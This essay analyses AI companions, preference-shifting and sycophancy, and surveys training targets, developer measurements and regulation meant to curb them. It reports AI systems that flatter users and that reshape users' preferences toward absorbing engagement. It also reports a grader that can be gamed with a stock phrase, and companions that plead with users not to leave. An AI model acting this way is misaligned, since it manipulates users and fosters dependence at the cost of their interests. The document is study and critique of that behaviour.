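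Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in practice, because inaction always passes and other policies may not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and in Bob's case inaction is the only policy that passes. The objection doesn't apply to the companion example, because the user prefers support to no companion in both states. That would change if the user could also reach a state in which she believed that talking to machines is degrading and scored support at −1 and no companion at 0. ParetoUD would then rule out even the supportive companion.

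### When new users already enjoy flattery

So far, the new user has disliked the absorbing companion, which may be unrealistic. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found relationship-seeking models more engaging from the first session, and most participants in the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic chatbot after a short trial. So suppose that a new user scores an absorbing session at 5 instead of 1, just above the 4 she gives to support, and that everything else stays the same.

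| Objective | Best policy if a new user scores absorption at 1 | Best policy if she scores it at 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Absorbing throughout (33 against 20) | Absorbing throughout (37 against 20) |
| Final reward | Absorbing throughout (40 against 20) | Absorbing throughout (40 against 20) |
| Initial reward | Supportive throughout (20 against 5) | Absorbing throughout (25 against 20) |
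| Natural shifts reward | Supportive throughout (20 against 5) | Absorbing throughout (25 against 20) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Supportive throughout | Supportive four times, then absorbing (21 against 20) |
| Myopic reward | Supportive throughout | Absorbing throughout |
| Privileged reward | Supportive if the developer privileges N, absorbing if C | Absorbing either way |
| ParetoUD | Supportive, with at most one absorbing session | Absorbing throughout |

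Changing one number has removed nearly all the protection. Initial reward, myopic reward and ParetoUD now recommend the absorbing companion every evening, whereas before they all excluded it or limited it to one session. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the case is no longer normatively ambiguous, because the new user and the adapted user agree on the best policy. Any worry that she may be neglecting her friends affects the calculation only if it lowers one of her scores.

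Only the constrained objective still forbids changing her preferences, however much she would enjoy the change. It fails in the last session, because the inaction baseline is defined for her state at the start of each session but not after the final one, so a change made at the very end doesn't count. This matters little in a five-session example, but it would matter if a company treated each month's subscription as a separate problem, because changes made on the last day of every month would then not count.

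Kanwal and Tran's limit on how far a system may shift preferences would close this gap. Their "influence budget" caps the sum, over time, of the distance between the user's expected preferences under the system and under some reference policy. If the distance between N and C is 1, absorbing sessions every evening use up 5 units, because she is in C after each of them. A budget of 2 would allow them only on the last two evenings. A budget below 1 would rule out a change that is sure to happen, even on the last evening, since the sum includes her state at the end.

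Unlike a ban, a budget allows some change. But it compares expected preferences, so the result depends on which users are averaged. If a company averages over all its users, completely transforming one person in ten uses no more of the budget than shifting everyone by a tenth. The simulated chatbot that gave harmful encouragement to only 2% of users would look almost harmless by that measure.

### What would have happened without the companion

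Bans and budgets both need an estimate of how people would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues admit that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means in practice, and they recommend more caution when it is hard. Social media researchers have faced the same problem. To measure a recommender system's effects, they have compared it with a chronological feed, another company's system, random recommendations and no platform at all.

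Most of these baselines have a counterpart for companions, such as a neutral chatbot, a rival product or no AI. A flattering companion might change users a great deal compared with no companion, but very little compared with rival products, because they flatter users too.

Kanwal and Tran point out that the right baseline depends on the setting. An educational system might be allowed to change a pupil as much as a human tutor would. A company could argue that its companion should be free to influence people as much as a good friend does. But friends influence people in many directions, and somebody would have to decide which friend to use as the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open.

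For any baseline, the most convincing estimate would come from a randomized trial in which some people go without AI. In one such trial, by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks. But two weeks without AI after years of use isn't the same as never having used it. In the five-session example, a user who has already reached C stays there whether or not she gives up the companion. The absorbing companion's influence on her, measured from that point, is zero, so the ban on changing preferences would permit it every evening.

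Carroll and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to use many people's histories to learn how preferences develop. This assumes that people in the same cognitive state respond to the same events in the same way, and it requires data from every relevant condition. That data becomes harder to get as companions spread. If 95% of teenagers use them, the other 5% may have unusually strict parents or full social lives, which would make them a poor guide to how the rest would have turned out without companions.

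People who don't use AI companions are still affected by those who do. Suppose a survey scores interest in AI companionship from 0 to 100. A typical student scores 60 with a companion, 50 if she alone gives hers up, and 30 if neither she nor anyone around her has one. A trial that assigns companions to individual students would measure an effect of 10 points, although the total effect is 30. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) partly addresses this problem by modelling a whole population instead of a single user. In its model, changing conditions and the pattern of social ties affect what alignment achieves.

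Researchers and companies can still measure some partial baselines. A company could withhold a new version of its companion from a random tenth of its users for a year, which would measure the effect of the new version but not of companions in general. Researchers could assign whole schools, instead of individuals, to early or late access. They could also start recording the preferences of children who are now too young to use companions. No published estimate of an inaction baseline for AI companions seems to exist yet.

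### The moment and the considered view

The change from 1 to 5 in the new user's score for absorption could describe two different people, one who dislikes flattery and one who enjoys it, or one person measured in two ways. Absorption gets a 5 if the company records which reply she picks on the spot, and a 1 if it asks her the next morning whether the evening was well spent.

Carroll and colleagues define a reward function in their model as whatever a reward-learning method infers from a person in a given state. They note that these methods also pick up temptation. A system that learns only from behaviour may infer that people prefer clickbait, or a doughnut they had resolved not to eat. A developer therefore has to decide how to measure preferences as well as when.

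*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this conflict within a single person. A reflective part of the user decides whether to engage with what the system offers, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The system tries to maximize the time spent. One example is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode lengthens conversations and may delay real progress.

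A user can teach such a system what she wants by refusing the tempting option, but she has to refuse it often. Suppose an affirming conversation lasts 30 minutes on average and a useful one lasts 10. If she always accepts both, the system gets three times as much of her time by affirming her. Affirmation becomes the worse choice for the system only if she accepts fewer than one in three affirming conversations. Each time she refuses, she gives up a conversation that would have had some value, and she benefits only later.

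Shirali shows that users need a critical degree of foresight to steer the system rather than be steered by it. Adding a button that does nothing except signal "I don't want this" can greatly reduce the foresight required, because users can then object without giving up the conversation. This could help a lonely person at midnight, who may not be planning far ahead. But Shirali assumes that users' interests stay fixed during a session and that their reflective side controls whether they engage. If months of use change what users think on reflection, they may stop pressing the button.

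The five-session example shows how much can depend on the type of evaluation. Suppose the momentary scores are those from the second version, where a new user gives absorption a 5 and an adapted user gives it an 8, but her considered scores hardly change. On reflection, she gives no companion a 3 and support a 4 both when she is new and when she has adapted, while her score for absorption rises only from 1 to 2.

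| Whose preferences count | Momentary scores: absorbing against supportive | Reflective scores: absorbing against supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 25 against 20 | 5 against 20 |
| Current | 37 against 20 | 9 against 20 |
| Final | 40 against 20 | 10 against 20 |

In this version of the example, the result does not depend on whether the new user or the adapted user does the judging. Momentary scores favour absorption at every point, and reflective scores favour support at every point. In the first version, the result did depend on who judged, because the adapted user's high score for absorption could have been her considered view. The choice between momentary and reflective evaluation therefore matters as much as the choice of time. If a company learns its users' preferences only from quick choices between replies, it may get the same result whether it aims to serve their past,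 present or future preferences.

Reflective scores are slower and more expensive to collect, and they aren't a neutral standard either. Outside influence can shape them, as in Watson's example of *Brave New World*. If the adapted user sincerely scores absorption at 8 the next morning, asking her to reflect has not resolved the conflict between her current and earlier preferences.

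## What could replace momentary approval as a target

Researchers have proposed several measures to replace quick choices between replies as a training target. Each still requires someone to decide what counts as a good result, and a system can score well on any of them without doing its user much good.

### Ratings after the result is known

The simplest change is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. A shopper who has just heard that a television suits her needs rates the chatbot highly because she expects to like the television. In simplified form:

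immediate rating = benefit she expects, given what she believes after the conversation

hindsight rating = benefit she sees, given how things turned out

A chatbot can raise a shopper's immediate rating by making her too optimistic about a television, but this doesn't raise her hindsight rating because it doesn't make the television any better.

Waiting for real results would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice would be hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate what the user would decide and what would happen next, and collected the rating afterward. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

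They then tested two versions of a small model on 200 people, who shopped for products whose features they couldn't see. One version had learned from immediate ratings and the other from hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
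| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer either version.

As in shopping, users can judge some companion conversations by their results. A man who follows advice about a quarrel with his brother can judge a month later whether it helped. But the shopper's needs stay the same throughout, whereas a companion may change what its user wants. The user's later rating then reflects those changed preferences, as with the final reward objective. Delayed ratings can correct mistaken forecasts, but they don't solve preference drift.

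They also work only if people find out that something went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Approval was above average for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which Claude wrote a breakup message for the user to send unchanged. It was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since the researchers often identified the harm from the user's regret.

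### Well-being over weeks

A company could instead measure loneliness, mood or sleep over several weeks, though whoever chooses the questionnaire decides what counts as doing well. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that such measurements are practical and that their results can differ from ratings. People found the warm models more engaging but were no healthier for using them.

Well-being is a poor signal for training individual replies, because a monthly score reflects hundreds of replies and everything else that happened that month. It is better suited to choosing between two versions of a companion before a launch. A company needs about 4,400 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations at the usual significance level. OpenAI can easily test that many users, but a small app would find it difficult.

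A company could also improve its average by losing its unhappiest users. Suppose 80 users rate their lives at 6 out of 10 and 20 rate theirs at 2, for an average of 5.2. If half of the unhappy ones leave, the average rises to about 5.6, although nobody is better off. To prevent this, the company would have to follow up with everyone who started using the app, including those who later deleted it.

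It is also unclear how much improvement a company could show. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which reduced symptoms in the short term in some settings. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness in the long term was still emerging.

### Judgments in advance and on reflection

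Users could set the standard themselves. A woman might tell her companion that she wants to be asleep by eleven and to keep going to choir practice. The company would then measure how well the companion supports these plans, whatever she says at midnight. Or the company could ask her the next morning whether the conversation was a good use of her evening.

The main attraction of both methods is that they leave the decision with the user. They have the same weaknesses as initial preferences and reflection. An instruction she gave in January may be a bad guide by June if she has since left the choir because she disliked the conductor. One compromise would be to let her change any instruction but delay the change until the next day, so that she can't revise her plans on impulse.

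A company could game advance instructions by suggesting them. If the sign-up page offers "be there for me whenever I need you" as a ready-made goal, many users will accept it, and the company can then describe constant availability as their considered wish. It could also game reflective ratings by having the companion ask for them, since users may hesitate to criticise a companion they are fond of. A plain email from the company would probably get franker answers.

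There is little direct evidence that either method helps companion users. Shirali's result about a button for signalling "I don't want this" is encouraging, but it comes from a mathematical model.

### Competence, autonomy and relatedness

Kirk and colleagues look to psychology for a target in their paper on socioaffective alignment. They define the term as aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other socially and psychologically. In their account, the relationship can change both the user's goals and the user's judgment of whether the system is meeting them, whereas an ordinary account of alignment treats those goals as given.

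Kirk and colleagues use Basic Psychological Needs Theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, to describe what a good relationship would support. According to the theory, people do well when they can master things (competence), make their own choices (autonomy) and feel connected to others (relatedness). Kirk and colleagues connect each need to a dilemma.

If a companion's target is the user's competence, someone has to decide how much discomfort now is worth how much skill later. A companion that writes a nervous man's messages to his landlord solves his immediate problem, but he may never learn to write them himself. A companion that makes him try first is less pleasant and perhaps more useful.

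Autonomy raises the question of how much of a decision is the person's own and how much is the system's. A companion could help someone sort through too much information and make a decision. But people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the companion could also end up making the decision for them. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preferences are hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice.

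If relatedness is the target, it is unclear how to weigh the benefits of a companion that works well against its effects on human relationships. The companion may relieve loneliness, but someone used to company without friction may become less able to compromise or to accept that other people are different.

The theory gives developers three things to look for instead of one, but no rule for trading them off. A questionnaire about the three needs would also be easy to game, since constant praise could make a user feel competent and the companion alone could make them feel connected. Counting the skills users gain or how often they see friends would be harder to fake, but it would penalise a companion for serving someone who is content with little human company.

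Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring autonomy at scale. They searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that an exchange could lead people to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really theirs, or actions that didn't fit their values. They don't count every lost skill as a harm, since someone who navigates by GPS can still go where they want. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

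The researchers also tested whether ordinary feedback training would correct disempowering behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite it, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model (also called a reward model) to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The researchers suggest training preference models to value empowerment explicitly, but their own grader sometimes failed one reply and passed another with identical advice only because the second added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained with this grader might learn to add the phrase and go on making people's decisions.

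### Deliberate friction

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* by Anat Perry of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, responds to the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues and argues that sycophantic AI distorts social judgment and behaviour. In a Stanford University article (2026), Cheng similarly worries that AI makes it too easy to avoid friction with other people, when some of that friction is productive. It is unpleasant for a woman to hear from a friend that she was unfair to her sister, but hearing it may save the sisters' relationship.

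A companion can create friction by disagreeing with the user, making the user attempt something before it helps, interrupting a long session or suggesting that the user call a friend. Kirk and colleagues mention barriers that discourage people from relying on AI help, so that they don't lose abilities they want to keep. A slow or confusing app also creates friction, but nobody learns anything from it, so the amount of friction is a bad target in itself.

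The evidence that agreement does harm is stronger than the evidence that friction helps. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so they can't show how much a chatbot's disapproval helps. Encouraging human contact may also achieve little. In some of the most dependent conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users avoided other sources of support even though Claude recommended them.

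A company that counts such recommendations could raise its score by ending every conversation with "maybe call a friend", which users would soon ignore. Asking whether they called anyone would be more informative but more intrusive. The suggestion can also be unkind to someone like the housebound man whose friends stopped visiting years ago. He might benefit more from help finding a telephone befriending service.

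Perry doesn't expect companies to solve the problem unprompted. In a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, she writes that developers could optimize AI for social goals or long-term personal development, but that these aims don't naturally fit measures based on engagement.

### Limits on warmth and a choice of style

A developer could also cap a model's warmth, measured by a steering multiplier or another model's score. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests users would lose little under a moderate cap, since the warmer models made no difference to their health.

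Warmth may be the wrong thing to limit, however, since Cheng and colleagues found effects from a reply's agreement but not from its tone. A chatbot could stay within a limit on warmth and still tell a user, in dry, formal language, that he was right to skip his brother's birthday. A company could also keep the chatbot's replies neutral and convey warmth through a voice, a face or an affectionate notification.

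Letting users choose accommodates differences between people instead of setting one limit for everyone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that ChatGPT users can select a style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. But the company still decides which options to offer and sets the default, which many people never change. In the January 2026 update that mentions these settings, OpenAI also made one model's default personality more conversational.

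Choice is also a weak protection against sycophancy, as Ibrahim and colleagues concluded. Because warmth can reduce accuracy, users who choose a warmer setting may get worse answers without realising it. It would be safer to let users choose the companion's manner but hold every setting to the same standard of accuracy.

### What developers say and measure

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec* (2025), the published guidelines for how its models should behave. The section prohibits any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This is unusual because it covers what users want as well as what they do. OpenAI gave the section its highest level of authority, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. In principle, it also applies to companion apps that other companies build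 on OpenAI's models. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the guidelines.

To know whether a relationship with ChatGPT has undermined someone's desire for human company, OpenAI would need to know what that desire would have been without it. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the company uses a simpler test, in which a language model grades whether replies break its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. The Decoder reports that compliance with these policies rose from 50% to 97% with an October update. OpenAI also announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

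At about the same time, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users, this would be at least 1.2 million people. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational the following month. The two decisions are compatible if ChatGPT can become warmer without making users more dependent on it, but in the Kirk trial attachment rose with warmth over most of the range.

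OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage any user to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it, and the rules are stricter for teenagers. With users who seem to be under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and ChatGPT encourages them to take breaks during long use. The model did better than its predecessor on a test of emotional reliance among teenagers. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so its scores don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use.

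Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations, found with an automated tool, in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. A Claude model judged whether the replies were sycophantic by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

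Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Common failures were agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%.

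The company then wrote artificial conversations that imitated this pressure and had Claude grade its own possible replies against Anthropic's written principles. This replaces the user's approval with the developer's standard. To test the result, the researchers had newer models continue the first part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Many things changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to this training.

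Companion companies have described quite different aims. Li and colleagues report that Microsoft designed XiaoIce for emotional as well as practical competence, and Replika's chief executive spoke of users falling in love. These statements are several years old, and the companies' aims may have changed since.

| Company | Stated aim | Published measure | What the measure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
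| OpenAI | No relationship that undermines the capacity or desire for human ones | Share of replies to difficult prompts that follow its policy | Whether users grow attached or see friends less |
| Anthropic | Frank guidance without flattery or excessive engagement | Share of guidance conversations with sycophancy | What users did next, and whom they would have asked instead |
| Microsoft (XiaoIce) | Practical and emotional competence | Conversational turns per session | Whether longer conversations do users any good |

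OpenAI and Anthropic can improve their scores by changing what the model writes, without learning whether anyone's life has changed. Anthropic acknowledges this and proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. Li and colleagues recommend audits over longer periods and public records of safety-relevant changes, because a companion can change with every update.

### Rules that set another goal

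Most laws on companions concern disclosure, privacy or suicide, but a few rules limit use or influence. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires that, at least every three hours during continuing use, operators remind users they know are minors to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of any age, at the same interval, that they aren't communicating with a human, but it doesn't require a reminder to take a break.

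Few people will see these reminders. People in the survey of social AI users averaged about 47 minutes a day, and a three-hour rule applies only to very long sessions. A companion could also satisfy the rule with a notice that users dismiss in a second.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. The rules would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use and forbid providers to obstruct users who want to leave. They would also forbid companies to design products with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. This ban on certain design goals addresses the target itself, but a company could reply that it aimed only at satisfaction and that dependence was a side effect. To close this loophole, a regulator would have to judge companies by results as well as intentions.

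Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Unlike the Chinese draft, it covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed to have it. A companion that pleads with users not to leave might fall under the prohibition, but someone would have to show that the pleading distorted their choices and that the harm was significant. The prohibition would be much harder to apply to gradual preference drift.

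### Who gets to decide

All these substitutes except the user's own judgments give developers or governments more say over what is good for people. A model trained for approval flatters a user who likes flattery, whereas training for well-being, autonomy or human contact lets someone else decide that she should get less of it. OpenAI raises a similar worry about itself in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If the company trained models to follow or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

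Sharma and colleagues also take the worry seriously, arguing that people have to discover their own values and that an AI system which substitutes its judgment for the user's can disempower them even when it is meant to help. They also accept that the high ratings for disempowering conversations may reflect a genuine wish to defer. A woman who is tired of making decisions may want to be told what to cook, and she would find a companion that keeps asking about her values insufferable.

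One reply is that approval was never simply the user's own choice, because developers already decide whose ratings to collect, when to ask and how strongly to train on them. A thumbs-up button doesn't let a user say that she enjoyed the conversation but wishes she had gone to bed. Asking her the next morning, or following a plan she made in advance, would give her more control.

This doesn't answer the objection to well-being scores or compulsory friction, where the developer does decide. Keeping the rules narrow is a better reply there. A rule against pleading with people who want to leave barely restricts users, whereas a companion that tries to maximize how often its user sees friends imposes a view of how to live. Developers can also publish what they optimize, so that people who disagree can object or choose another product, though leaving is harder for someone already attached.

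Government rules also carry a privacy risk. The Chinese draft would have companies assess users' emotions and dependence, which means analysing some of the most private conversations people have. A government that can require this to protect users could also learn a great deal about them. Break reminders need only a clock, and researchers can study dependence in volunteers. A regulator that relied on these would miss some people in trouble, but it wouldn't need companies to analyse users' conversations.
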